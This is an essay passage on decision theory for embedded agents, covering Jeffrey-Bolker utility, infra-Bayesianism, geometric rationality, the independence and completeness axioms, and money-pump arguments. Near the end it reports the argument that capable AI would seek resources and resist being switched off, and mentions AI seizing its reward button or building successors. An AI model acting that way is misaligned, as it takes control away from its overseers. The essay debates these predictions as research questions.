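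On this view, utility is an uncertain quantity that the agent always has an estimate of. The agent may revise its estimates in any way, provided that nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets. Information about value can take many forms, including a general judgement that something is bad, even if nobody could turn that judgement into scores for particular cases. The estimates are not derived from an underlying utility function, and they need not ever converge to one.

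Such an agent presses the button in the simple case, because any doubt about its future behaviour makes waiting worse than pressing. It can go wrong when the reward grows with waiting. Suppose the reward for pressing starts at 10 and grows by 10% a day, while never pressing is worth −10. Emmy is 98% sure that if she waits today she will press tomorrow, and she gives the remaining 2% to never pressing. Waiting is then worth 0.98 × 11 − 0.02 × 10 = 10.58, which is more than 10, so she waits. If she is just as confident every day, she never presses the button.

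Logical induction doesn't guarantee that Emmy will find her mistake. Its prices need not converge to the truth about questions that no program can settle, such as whether someone will procrastinate forever. Demski accepts that her belief is coherent even though it is false. She has examined her own decision-making as well as she can and concluded that she will probably press the button. He adds that the people who built such a system might object strongly to what it did, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.

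### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, wrote a critical review that appears under the essay. She agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem for utility functions over physical worlds, but she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework contains only a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove that an agent built this way behaves well. Demski seems to expect logical induction to do all this, but in her view he hasn't shown that it can.

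This objection seems right. In the warm house example, Emmy keeps her value for "the house is warm", but nothing in the framework determines how that proposition relates to the new ones about molecules. If she finds a house that is warm by one test and cold by another, she needs a rule for deciding what she wanted all along. The averaging formula requires only that her answers be consistent with each other.

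Kosoy also denies that an agent has to give up its utility function to survive a change of ontology. Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps a utility function, although it replaces ordinary expectations and has a drawback, the monotonicity principle. In an earlier exchange with Demski, she described the basic idea, which is that the agent's utility function can use everyday concepts from the start. When the agent learns physics, it gains a finer model of how the things it already cares about behave, and its utility function doesn't change.

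Demski doubted that human values fit this pattern, because people move between ways of dividing up the world. He asked how one would reconcile the values of classical economics with those of a hippie, when the two talk about largely different things. Combining them takes philosophical work, not just averaging, and Demski sees no reason to assume that such work is ever finished. Kosoy replied that he was confusing what preferences an ideal agent can have with what humans are like. She thinks a utility function is a good first approximation of an ideal agent's preferences, but that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. She would have an AI learn how they change instead of deriving it from a theory of rationality.

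Kosoy isn't convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers don't yet fully understand agents with computable ones, and she would rather start there. With discontinuous preferences, there may also be no best policy. In the version of the button problem with a growing reward, pressing on any given day is worse than pressing a day later, and never pressing is worst of all. Demski replied that he wants to cover every coherent preference, so as not to rule out some that humans have, and that an agent without a best policy could still aim to bound its losses.

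Her most precise objection is a counterexample. Demski's table works because he chose a convenient prior. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random by tossing coins, as in the Solomonoff prior, and that the button is pressed on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. The probability of any finite run of days is easy to compute by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it.

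Running more programs gives only a lower bound on the probability of halting. If programs with a total probability of 0.3 have halted so far, that probability is at least 0.3 and the expected utility is at least −4. The remaining programs may halt later or run forever, and no general method can determine which. So in this case the expectation, like the utility function, can't be computed.

A remark Demski had made to another commenter suggests a reply. The problem arises from requiring the probability of "the button is pressed at some time" to equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. Demski would drop this requirement, because no agent can enforce a rule about infinitely many of its beliefs. Emmy could then be certain that the button will be pressed eventually, and no finite number of days without a press could contradict her. Her expectation would be easy to compute, but the same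 belief lets a procrastinator wait forever. Kosoy's example therefore seriously weakens the claim that expectations stay manageable when utility functions don't. The claim holds for some priors, but for others Emmy has to settle for an estimate that may never become accurate.

### A generalization and a departure

Looking back at the essay, Demski wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and had put the computability requirement into the view he was attacking because he "secretly wanted to make 3 different points". The points were that one can define beliefs directly on events, that one can do the same with utility, and that an uncomputable utility function is less strange if the agent works only with expectations and never has to use the function itself. He added that Jeffrey seemed to have had most of these insights decades earlier. He had already conceded to a commenter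 that the essay doesn't make much of a case against utility functions, and shows at most that a plausibly more useful alternative exists.

Kosoy's counterexample affects only the claim about computability. Someone could insist on computable utilities and still agree that an agent smaller than its world should attach probabilities and values to events it can think about. This second claim matters most for Emmy, and it doesn't depend on the button.

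Demski calls his position "a conservative view" and writes that he holds "close to Bayesian expected utility theory", although the title suggests that he had turned against expected utility. His description is accurate for the Jeffrey-Bolker part. Anyone who has a probability distribution and a utility function over worlds can convert them into Jeffrey's terms by treating events as sets of worlds and giving each event its average utility. (Bolker's requirement that every event can be split further is a technical obstacle, which later work largely removed.) An agent that maximizes expected utility in the old sense is thus a special case of an agent that maximizes value in Jeffrey's sense. The more general agent still ranks all its options and picks the best, and its values are still averages weighted by probability. Demski had heard that a highly non-constructive conversion exists in the other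 direction, but hadn't been able to find it.

His use of logical induction takes him further from the expected-utility ideal. Jeffrey's agent obeys the averaging formula at every moment, but a logical inductor's prices may be inconsistent on any given day. When they are, the value the inductor puts on a bet can depend on how the bet is described, so it has no single ranking of its options to maximize.

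## The view that an axiom of expected utility should go

Demski saw himself as staying close to Bayesian expected utility theory, but Garrabrant, his co-author on "Embedded Agency", moved much further away. In a 2022 forum comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant wrote that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". He and several others reject one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their expected utility theorem doesn't apply to the agents he and the others describe. Some reject completeness, but most reject independence, the rule that mixing the same third lottery into two options must not change which one the agent prefers.

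Only some of these proposals come from thinking about embedded agents. The others start from fairness, compounding wealth or goods that are hard to compare, and would apply equally well to an agent outside its environment, like Alexei playing his video game.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is the most closely tied to embeddedness. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (Diffractor) developed it, with most of the ideas coming from Kosoy. They begin *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) with the failure of realizability, which they consider unavoidable for an agent inside its world. Learning theory has classical results for learners that only make predictions in this situation, but few for learners that also act.

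Kosoy and Appel respond by requiring the agent to learn less about its world. An agent that can't learn the whole truth may still learn that some part of the world follows a rule, such as "every other digit is a zero". Their hypotheses are therefore sets of probability distributions. The set for this rule contains every distribution that obeys it, and the agent doesn't consider any member more probable than another. Emmy's two hypotheses about the machine that printed runs of zeros and ones were both false, but "every block of 40 digits contains 20 ones" would have been true, because it doesn't specify the order of the digits.

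Given a hypothesis H, the agent picks the policy π whose expected utility is highest in the worst case:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[u]$$

Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst distribution μ. If there is no such adversary, the agent does at least as well as this guarantee, and usually better. (Sets of distributions are an old idea in the theory of imprecise probability, where they are called credal sets. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory's central objects generalize them.)

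An agent like this violates independence. Suppose Emmy knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7. She can bet on either side, and a correct bet pays $10. In the worst case for a bet on heads, the chance of heads is 0.3 and the bet is worth $3. A bet on tails also guarantees an expected $3, so she ranks the two bets equally. Now let her toss a second coin, known to be fair, to decide which side to bet on. If the first coin's chance of heads is *p*, her expected winnings are

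$$\tfrac12\times 10p+\tfrac12\times 10(1-p)=5$$

whatever *p* is. The coin toss guarantees $5, so she prefers it to both bets.

This violates independence. If we mix a half chance of "bet on tails" into each of the original bets, the bet on heads becomes the coin toss and the bet on tails stays the same. Emmy was indifferent between the original bets, so she should also be indifferent between the mixed ones, but she values the coin toss at $5 and the bet on tails at $3.

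When Emmy knows the chance of heads exactly, her set has one member and she is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. When she doesn't, she still has one utility function and picks the option with the highest score. Infra-Bayesianism changes the belief part of the premise, and independence fails as a result.

Many people choose in a similar way in a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. They would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires the probability of black to be below 1/3, and the second requires it to be above 1/3. An agent that considers every possible mix of black and yellow, and compares bets by their lowest expected winnings, makes both choices. Those winnings are about $33 for red and $0 for black, and about $67 for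 "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow".

Kosoy and Appel don't assume that a fair second coin is available. A source of random bits that the rest of the world can never observe or influence would be another boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In their theory, the agent uses only deterministic policies, and tossing a coin means operating a device in the world, which may be biased or insecure. If Emmy knows only that the second coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, her guarantee falls from $5 to $4.60. If something sees how the second coin lands before it sets the bias of the first, her guarantee falls back to $3.

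Learning from observations is also harder with sets. In one of Kosoy and Appel's examples, a fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two worlds and has no probabilities for them. In the matching world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reverse world, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, which leaves two policies:

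| Policy | Matching world | Reverse world | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails" every time. Then the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

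Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent remember how much expected utility it would have got from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the matching world and 0.25 in the reverse world. Adding these amounts back restores the guarantees in the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned. It stays consistent over time by giving weight to a branch that can no longer happen.

This makes the agent behave much like one that follows UDT, the rule of choosing a policy before any observation. Problems with predictors also require an infinite reward, called Nirvana, which the agent receives if its action ever contradicts the prediction. For Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains two worlds, one in which the predictor expected the agent to take one box and one in which it expected the agent to take both. Murphy picks the worst world for the agent, which is always the one where the prediction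 is right. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. A later comment under the post says that this "weird hack that happens to work" now follows directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

The weak point is the choice of the set. If Emmy's hypothesis allowed any chance of heads from 0 to 1, each bet would guarantee nothing, and she would rather have a penny than a $10 bet on either side. A wide set makes her very cautious, and it isn't obvious whether this caution comes from her evidence or from a preference for safety. A Bayesian would treat the unknown coin as fair and value either bet at $5. The case for infra-Bayesianism is that a guarantee still holds if the Bayesian's guess is wrong, as it often will be for an agent much smaller than its world.

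### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel later applied these beliefs to an agent that gives its own point of view no special place in the universe. They call the theory infra-Bayesian physicalism, and AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) discusses it. The agent has joint beliefs about the physical state of the universe and about what programs output, and uses them to infer which programs the universe is running. Emmy can then find herself in the world by finding where it runs her code.

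The theory keeps a utility function by defining it over these facts about programs, including which programs run and what they output. The function needn't refer to atoms or to the agent's sensors, so it can still apply if the physics changes. The agent maximizes the function's worst-case expectation instead of an ordinary average.

The function must obey the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional program can never make an outcome worse. Many people prefer that a miserable simulated life never take place, but an agent of this kind can't have that preference.

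### Fairness among the parts of an agent

Garrabrant's own alternative, which he calls geometric rationality, starts from fairness. An ordinary maximizer has one utility function. Garrabrant's agent has several, each scoring outcomes from 0 to 1, with weights w that add up to one. To value a lottery L, the agent calculates its expected utility separately under each function and then takes the weighted geometric mean:

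$$V(L)=\prod_i\big(\mathbb{E}_L[u_i]\big)^{w_i}$$

With a single utility function, this is ordinary expected utility. With several, neglecting any one of them lowers the product. Suppose two equally weighted parts of an agent want opposite things, so each outcome scores 1 for one part and 0 for the other. Either outcome has a value of 0. A coin toss between them gives each part an expected score of 0.5, for a value of 0.5. The agent strictly prefers the coin toss to both outcomes, which an expected-utility maximizer never does.

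Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, again called Alice and Bob, whom he treats as one agent. They have to decide where to live. Suppose they have equal weight and these utilities:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| California | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the choice is only between Atlanta and Boston, the products are 0.12 and 0.16, so they pick Boston. (With equal weights, the products rank the options in the same order as the geometric means.) Then Bob hears of a job in California. There is an 80% chance that he will get an offer, in which case they will certainly go. They need a plan for the other 20%:

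- Atlanta: Alice expects 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob expects 0.84. The product is about 0.370.
- Boston: Alice expects 0.40 and Bob expects 0.88. The product is 0.352.

So if the offer doesn't come, they will move to Atlanta. Bob already does very well in the likely case, and it seems fair for Alice to get her way in the other. But the couple has reversed its preference between two cities because of a third option common to both plans, which violates independence.

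A reader replied that the couple needs only a more detailed utility function. If an outcome includes whether the offer came, the couple can score cities by Bob's utilities when it came and by Alice's when it didn't. The couple then prefers Atlanta when the offer didn't come, and still satisfies every axiom.

This works for one fixed chance of an offer, but the couple's choice depends on that chance. With the utilities in the table, they plan on Boston when the chance is below 25% and on Atlanta when it is higher. A utility function that depends only on the city and the offer can't produce both plans. One could add the chance to the outcome, so that "Boston after an 80% chance of California" differs from "Boston after a 10% chance". But with outcomes described this finely, any choices can satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that the axiom then can't be used to criticize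 anyone's choices.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson limits this move by counting two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. So the dispute is whether the couple may reasonably care how likely the lost job had been. Garrabrant thinks they may, since fairness depends on what each of them stood to gain.

Other readers doubted that a couple has preferences. They saw the plan as a rule for settling disagreements, and pointed out that Bob could pay Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant assumes the stakes are too large for such a payment. He also asks why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, since a person has to reconcile different wishes too.

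That question is the main link to embeddedness, because Emmy is also made of parts. But the example only requires several sets of values that deserve a fair share, and an agent outside its world could have those too.

### Dai's copies and the updateless agent

In 2009, two months before he wrote up UDT, Wei Dai published an argument against independence that does depend on an agent's place in the world. Suppose someone copies Emmy while she sleeps. She and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons, and neither knows which of them is the original. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. Their only aim is for at least one of them to get the working vaccine.

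Emmy and the copy think alike, so they press the same button. The chance that someone is protected is 50% if they press A or B, and 100% if they press C. Yet to Emmy, C is just a 50% chance of vaccine A and a 50% chance of vaccine B, and she is indifferent between those.

According to Dai, independence makes sense when only one of the possibilities is real, because what Emmy would prefer in one possible world then shouldn't depend on what happens in another. Here both possibilities are real, since one person is the original and another is the copy, and what happens to one affects how much the other's vaccine matters. Vladimir Nesov extended the point to ordinary uncertainty in the comments. Possible worlds can affect one another if agents in one can work out what agents in another would do, as Bob does in Alice's card game.

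An agent in Alexei's position can't face these cases, since nothing in the game copies or predicts him. But the independence that fails here is the assumption that each room, or each card, can be judged on its own. If Emmy scores complete worlds instead, button C protects someone for certain, A and B do so half the time, and expected utility recommends C. UDT also scores complete worlds, and when it maximizes expected utility over policies, it satisfies all four axioms at the level of policies.

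In a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai says that he kept expected utility in UDT for uncertainty about mathematics only as "a temporary placeholder", and that as far as he knows, nobody has solved that problem.

Garrabrant draws the stronger conclusion that "all of utility theory is wrong", and he thinks the discovery of UDT should have made people see this. He says that every argument for utility he knows assumes that an agent stops caring about worlds its observations have ruled out, an assumption UDT drops. Alice and Bob behave like updateless agents when they stick with Atlanta after the offer fails to come, since California still influences their choice even though it is no longer possible.

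This shows less than Garrabrant claims. An updateless agent can rank its policies by expected utility or by his geometric mean, and refusing to update doesn't favour either. UDT weakens an argument for the independence axiom, but by itself gives no reason to violate it.

### Hammond's result and the price of a plan

The argument that UDT weakens is about exploitation. *On The Independence Axiom* gives its best version as a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond, about agents who choose in stages while uncertainty resolves. It has two conditions:

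- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out whatever plan it made at the start.
- Consequentialism: at every stage, the agent judges its options only by what is still possible. (The ethical theory of the same name is a separate matter.)

Hammond showed that an agent that meets both conditions must satisfy independence. Someone who rejects independence must therefore give up one of them, and giving up dynamic consistency exposes the agent to a money pump.

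Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on someone who sees it coming. Take a player who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million. She owns a ticket that a draw will cancel with probability 1/3. If it survives, it gives her an even chance of $3 million, so for now it is worth a one-third chance of $3 million. A dealer tells her exactly what he will do:

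1. Before the draw, he offers to go away for $1.
2. If she refuses and the ticket survives, he offers to swap it for $1 million.

She knows that she will accept the second offer if it comes, because she prefers the certain million. Refusing to pay the dollar would therefore leave her with a two-thirds chance of $1 million. She would rather have her one-third chance of $3 million, even at a cost of $1, so she pays. But she could have kept the same ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

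Yudkowsky's version, in which a player pays to move a switch and pays again to move it back, works only against people who don't look ahead. Someone who knew she would move the switch back wouldn't have paid to move it in the first place. In Gustafsson's version, the player loses her dollar because she looks ahead.

She can escape by giving up consequentialism. In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen described *resolute choice*, in which the agent selects the best plan for the whole problem and sticks to it. A resolute player plans to refuse both offers. If the ticket survives, she keeps it, even though she would take the million if she considered only what was left, so the dealer gets nothing. Likewise, Alice and Bob won't pay a penny to exchange Atlanta for Boston after the job falls through, and the infra-Bayesian agent says "tails" after heads.

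*On The Independence Axiom* concludes that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. It compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it.

The essay's main example of resolute choice is ergodicity economics, a theory about wealth that compounds. If each round of a bet multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance, her expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together leave her 10% poorer. According to the theory, she should maximize the long-run growth rate of her wealth rather than her expected wealth.

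This is a poor case against independence. As a commenter noted, an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth makes the same choices about such bets and satisfies all the axioms. The essay's author replied that the two differ for bets that add to wealth instead of multiplying it. Another commenter objected that the theory then can't compare bets of different kinds, which would violate completeness. The theory also has little to do with embeddedness in Demski and Garrabrant's sense, since the same arithmetic would apply to a gambler outside her world.

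### Gustafsson against resolute choice

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops looking attractive once someone spells out how it works. He examines six versions of it. Applied to the player who has refused the dealer's first offer and now holds a surviving ticket, his main objections are these:

- She may keep the ticket although she prefers the million. She is then acting against her own preference, when that preference is supposed to include everything she cares about.
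- She may have changed her preferences when she made the plan, so that she now wants the ticket. But if she has to replace her old preferences to avoid losing money, this is evidence that something was wrong with them.
- The plan may leave her unable to accept the swap. Then she had an extra option at the start, the option of tying her own hands, and the dealer's game didn't include it.
- She may care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson finds this irrational, because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and whatever she has passed up is a sunk cost.

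The essay's author replied that an agent can have unchanging preferences about the whole course of events from the beginning. Such an agent neither acts against its preferences at the second offer nor revises them. Gustafsson would presumably answer that the agent then cares about possibilities that are already gone. His argument assumes that the right choice at any point depends only on what can still happen, which is Hammond's consequentialism.

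Embeddedness matters to the dispute here. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Derek Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver even once she is in town, because the driver's prediction in the desert depended on what she would do now. Anyone who agrees has accepted that a good choice can depend on more than the possibilities still open, so they can't use consequentialism as a general premise to defend independence. Many people who defend expected utility against Garrabrant do agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the hitchhiker.

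However, the hitchhiker has a reason to look back that the ticket holder doesn't. Her disposition to pay gets her a ride out of the desert, whereas the draw that decides whether the ticket survives isn't affected by what the ticket holder would do afterwards. Someone could hold that the past matters only when something in it responded to one's policy. On that view, the Allais preferences are still a mistake, while UDT's choices are correct.

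Defenders of UDT can also support independence without judging each stage separately. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, Fallenstein did so in 2012 by imagining a perfect Bayesian adviser who chooses once, among complete plans for every possible situation. She compared independence to the rule that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better. Alice and Bob would reject the analogy, because for them a plan's value in one case depends on what the other case gives to each of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether an ideal agent may care how benefits are spread across possibilities, and no money pump can settle that for an agent that keeps to its plans.

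### Incomplete preferences

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley, who criticizes coherence arguments in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates a third possibility with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose someone prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley and Gustafsson call a *preferential gap*, and no single utility function can represent her preferences.

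Emmy is too small to compare every pair of options in advance, but Gustafsson answers that completeness doesn't require her to. An agent has complete preferences if it would reach a ranking whenever it compared two options, just as a calculator can work out any sum someone enters without storing every sum. Any gaps in Emmy's preferences must therefore come from something other than her size, such as values with no common measure, and an agent outside its world could have those too.

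Thornley's main claim is that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, which gives up something the agent cares about for nothing. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker don't involve dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments restrict only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky relied on for rigour, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The case for completeness must therefore rest on money-pump arguments, whose assumptions are debatable.

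In the simplest pump, someone who has the egg swaps it for the album and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Her gaps permit both trades, but they don't force her to make either. Gustafsson accepts that a pump of this kind is a poor way to exploit anyone and constructs one that does force her. She starts with the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

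1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Take the album in exchange for the egg.
4. Take the album in exchange for the egg and pay $1.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, because she has a gap between the egg and the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar, which is worse than the album, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the album. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer she would be choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with the egg minus $2 and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free.

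Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she has refused the album, she won't later take the album minus a dollar, and if she has refused to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2. She can then refuse all four offers and keep her egg. The rule never makes her act against a preference, provided she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Because she knows what is coming, she turns down an option only if something that isn't worse will still be available.

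Gustafsson discusses a similar approach, in which the agent follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to depart from it. He admits that his charge of acting against one's preferences doesn't apply here, but objects that departing from the plan at the last offer wouldn't be irrational. Her only reason for avoiding the album minus a dollar was that she could have had the album for free, and by then she no longer can.

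This objection seems weaker than his case against resolute choice about independence. It shows at most that an agent is free to break the rule, and she gives up nothing she wants by following it. Without completeness, some of his other arguments weaken, since those for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence assume it. For continuity, he claims only something close to a money pump anyway.

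John Wentworth proposes picturing an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function, that accepts a trade only if it makes no member worse off. Such a committee can't be money-pumped, because some member will veto any trade that leaves it with less of everything. But the committee has no utility function of its own, and what it ends up with depends on what it started with. If one member values eggs and another values albums, for example, the committee will keep whichever it already has rather than trade it for the other.

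Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that the committee has a reason to give up its vetoes. Suppose the egg member would gain 10 units of utility and the album member would lose 1 from half the offers the committee receives, and the reverse is true for the other half. With vetoes, the committee refuses every offer. If the members agree beforehand to accept both kinds, each gains 4.5 units per offer on average. A committee that makes enough agreements like this starts to behave as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

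The agreement removes some of the gaps in the committee's preferences, but not all of them. Accepting both kinds of offer is consistent with any exchange rate from ten egg units per album unit to one egg unit per ten album units, so the committee still needn't rank options whose costs and benefits are closer together than that. The members also have to keep their word. When an egg offer arrives, the album member loses by accepting it and would like its veto back. So the argument that an agent will complete its preferences depends on the agent sticking to an earlier plan, and Gustafsson says a rational agent shouldn't do that for the plan's own sake.

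## Whether the critique undermines predictions that advanced AI will maximize utility

The dispute over the axioms is about how an ideal agent should choose, but people also use expected utility to predict what advanced AI will do. Their argument, which goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and to Yudkowsky, is that if an AI's choices fit no utility function, someone can offer it trades that leave it worse off for certain. A sophisticated AI will avoid such losses because they get in the way of acting competently, so it will behave as though it maximizes expected utility. Such an AI will probably try to get money and computing power and to stay switched on, even against people's wishes, because these help with almost any goal.

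Thornley and others dispute the claim about trades. The embedded-agency critique suggests a different objection, that no physical system could be the predicted maximizer.

### The argument from physical impossibility

Garrabrant called expected utility maximization a mistake in a reply to the forum post *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. The post argues against expecting AI systems at or above human level to maximize expected utility, and describes talk about the dangers of such maximizers as somewhere between a distraction and actively harmful. One reason it gives is that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train AI, strengthens particular actions in particular situations, so it may produce values that depend on the context instead of one fixed ranking of outcomes.

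Another critic, in a forum comment, argues from embeddedness:

1. Classical expected-utility theory treats an agent's calculations as if they had no physical side effects, but a real computer uses energy and gives off heat.
2. It also treats the agent's hardware as separate from the world whose outcomes the agent cares about.
3. It therefore can't handle self-modification, uncertainty about logic, or copies of the agent in its environment.
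4. An idealized maximizer is thus physically impossible, and not just hard to produce by training.
5. An argument about AI that assumes such maximizers and ignores embeddedness will miss much of what matters for alignment.

The claim of impossibility is too broad. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about patterns of preference, not hardware, and a small machine can have the right pattern over a small set of gambles. For example, a program that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout satisfies all four axioms for that set. But AIXI can't exist, and neither can an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

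Energy use is also less of a problem than the comment suggests, at least at first. Suppose a robot has a plan worth 10, and another minute of thought would raise the plan's value to 10.5 but use battery power worth 0.3. The robot can treat "think for another minute" as an action with a net gain of 0.2, and take it.

But working out those figures uses battery power too. If the robot first calculates whether working them out is worthwhile, it needs another calculation to justify that one, and so on. At some point it has to act without having compared the alternatives. So the objection is right that no physical agent maximizes expected utility over everything it does, including its own thinking. But the warnings about AI could still be right, because they may not require such an agent.

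### What "approximately" can mean

Defenders of the prediction reply that approximate coherence is enough. Chess programs have no preferences over most possible states of the world, yet the best ones beat every human player. Within chess, they pursue a win about as relentlessly as an ideal maximizer would. An AI that pursued goals outside chess in a similar way would be enough to justify the warnings about advanced AI.

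Some answers to *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* support this reply. One is that language models such as GPT-3 got their abilities by imitating people, which can't take a system far beyond the best human at each task. To go much further, a system has to choose actions for their consequences, and the classical arguments apply to such systems. Developers have since trained language models much more heavily by trial and error, which on this view makes the arguments more relevant. Another answer is that an expected-utility maximizer may be close to stable under self-reflection, so researchers who knew its utility function could predict what it would eventually do.

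Researchers also study expected-utility maximizers because they lack good mathematical models of weaker goal-directed systems, and so don't really know how to reason about such systems. The economist Robert Aumann did drop the completeness axiom, but the utility function is then no longer unique. The lack of good alternative models is not evidence that AI systems will resemble expected-utility maximizers.

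For an agent outside its world, "approximately" maximizing utility has a clear meaning. If the best action has an expected utility of 10 and the agent picks one worth 9.5, it falls short by 0.5. Measuring Emmy's shortfall the same way requires a value for the action she didn't take, and nobody knows how to define that value in general.

Take the agent that accepts $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. By its own calculation it has made the best possible choice, with a shortfall of zero. Anyone watching can see that it is $5 short. In the twin prisoner's dilemma even the onlookers disagree, because the shortfall depends on what they assume about the twin:

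| Emmy's choice | Shortfall if her twin's choice stays fixed | Shortfall if her twin's choice changes with hers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1 | $0 |
| Defect | $0 | $1 |

A defector is a perfect maximizer by one measure but gives up half of the available money by the other. In such cases, the claim that more capable systems come closer to the ideal has no definite meaning until someone specifies which ideal is meant.

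Defenders can restrict their claim to ordinary decisions, where nothing copies or predicts the agent and all the measures agree. If a purchasing system can buy the same part for $5 or $10, paying $5 is clearly better. Defenders can also set aside the ideal and judge a system by its results. If it keeps reaching the same outcome when people change the obstacles in its way, it is good at reaching that outcome, whichever theory of counterfactuals is right.

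Results give the warnings a firmer basis than coherence does, but an argument from results depends little on expected utility. The forum post's author would agree. People pursue goals without maximizing a simple utility function, and competition may favour AI systems that seek power whether or not their preferences are coherent. In a similar debate, another forum writer said that his doubts about utility functions had little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A commenter asked whether the argument from utility had been redundant all along.

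### What the embedded agency program predicts

Demski and Garrabrant did not set out to refute the prediction, and they do not forecast that AI systems will be bad at counterfactuals. They hope that better basic concepts will help future developers understand their systems, analyze their internal properties and be confident of how they will behave. They compare their work to science rather than engineering because it starts from whatever is confusing and works forward, instead of working back from what a particular system must do. They write that the arguments over which conceptual insights AI safety needs are fairly long, and that they haven't tried to settle them.

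One remark in "Embedded Agency" does bear on the reply about approximation, namely that dualism is an approximation "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems become smarter". The paper's examples suggest why. A more capable program might seize its reward button, redesign itself or build a successor. A weak one can't do any of these, so treating it as outside its world does little harm.

Defenders of the prediction expect AI systems to become more coherent as they improve, while Demski and Garrabrant expect the dualistic picture to become less accurate. Both could be right, because a system might make fewer foolish trades while facing more decisions about itself, its copies and its successors, for which nobody has defined the best choice.

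### Realism about rationality

People were already arguing about how much a theory of ideal agents can reveal about real AI before the first post on embedded agency appeared. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. (The page adds that people disagree even about what the disagreement is.)

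Ngo, an AI researcher, contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but no one can write a simple formula for it, because an organism's fitness depends on its whole body, genes and surroundings. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, and so will find it natural that there is an ideal decision theory, or that contradictory preferences are very bad even if they lead to no visible harm.

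Ngo was sceptical, partly because human minds and neural networks are both messy. A friend had told him that accepting a contradiction in one's moral intuitions was like accepting as an axiom that 51 is prime. In a much larger brain, the friend said, such a contradiction would break his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind might still consist of loosely connected parts, and that there may be no single correct way to scale him up. He later said the disagreement was about how much we can learn about the AI systems people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

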